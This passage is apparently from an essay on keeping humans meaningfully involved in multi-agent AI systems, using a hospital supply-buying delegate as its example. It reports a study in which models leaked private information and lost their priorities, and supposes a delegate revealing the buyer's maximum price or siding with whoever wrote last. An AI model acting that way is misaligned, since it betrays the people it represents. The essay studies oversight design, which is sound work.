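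People can steer agents partly by setting limits before the agents start. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 developers described doing this, such as by restricting which software libraries the agents could use. The developers still felt they had little control over how the agents worked, so people may also need a chance to change the plan later.

### Speaking through a delegate

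An AI delegate could read all 70,000 messages, bargain as fast as the other agents and contact the buyer only when necessary. The health service might tell it to protect dialysis patients, keep at least two saline suppliers and never accept a delivery later than Friday. The delegate could then object to a bad plan while the other agents were still discussing it.

The delegate needs to know what the buyer wants and keep to it under pressure. This is harder if it represents several people. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models with simulated users who had conflicting goals and different levels of authority. The models failed to keep their priorities stable and leaked more private information as the conversations went on. A delegate for both the finance office and the wards might therefore side with whichever wrote to it last, or reveal the hospital's maximum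 price to a supplier. Giving each person a separate delegate would avoid some of these conflicts but add agents to the group.

A delegate may also share the mistakes of the agents it negotiates with, as an AI reviewer may.

A protocol with a delegate still includes a human only if the buyer's absence would affect how the agents carry out the plan. If the buyer goes on holiday and the delegate and the other agents finish the plan as usual, the buyer was only a client, like the people in Christiano's picture, rather than a participant, however well the delegate did its job.

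If the agents must wait for the buyer's own answer about implants, the buyer takes part in decisions about implants, even if the delegate writes all the other messages. The health service could publish which subjects require a personal answer and count how often these answers changed the plan. If the buyer answered 50 questions in a year and the plan never changed, either the delegate had predicted every answer correctly or the agents were ignoring them. The buyer could find out which by occasionally giving an answer the delegate didn't expect.

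A protocol could also count as human-compatible if the buyer could take over from the delegate at any time, but the other agents would have to slow down when that happened. Somebody who needs 15 seconds to read a message can read only four a minute, even without replying. If the agents kept sending 100 messages a minute, the buyer would be allowed to take over but unable to keep up. The health service would need to test this regularly by having the buyer take over for an afternoon and checking that the hospitals still got their supplies.
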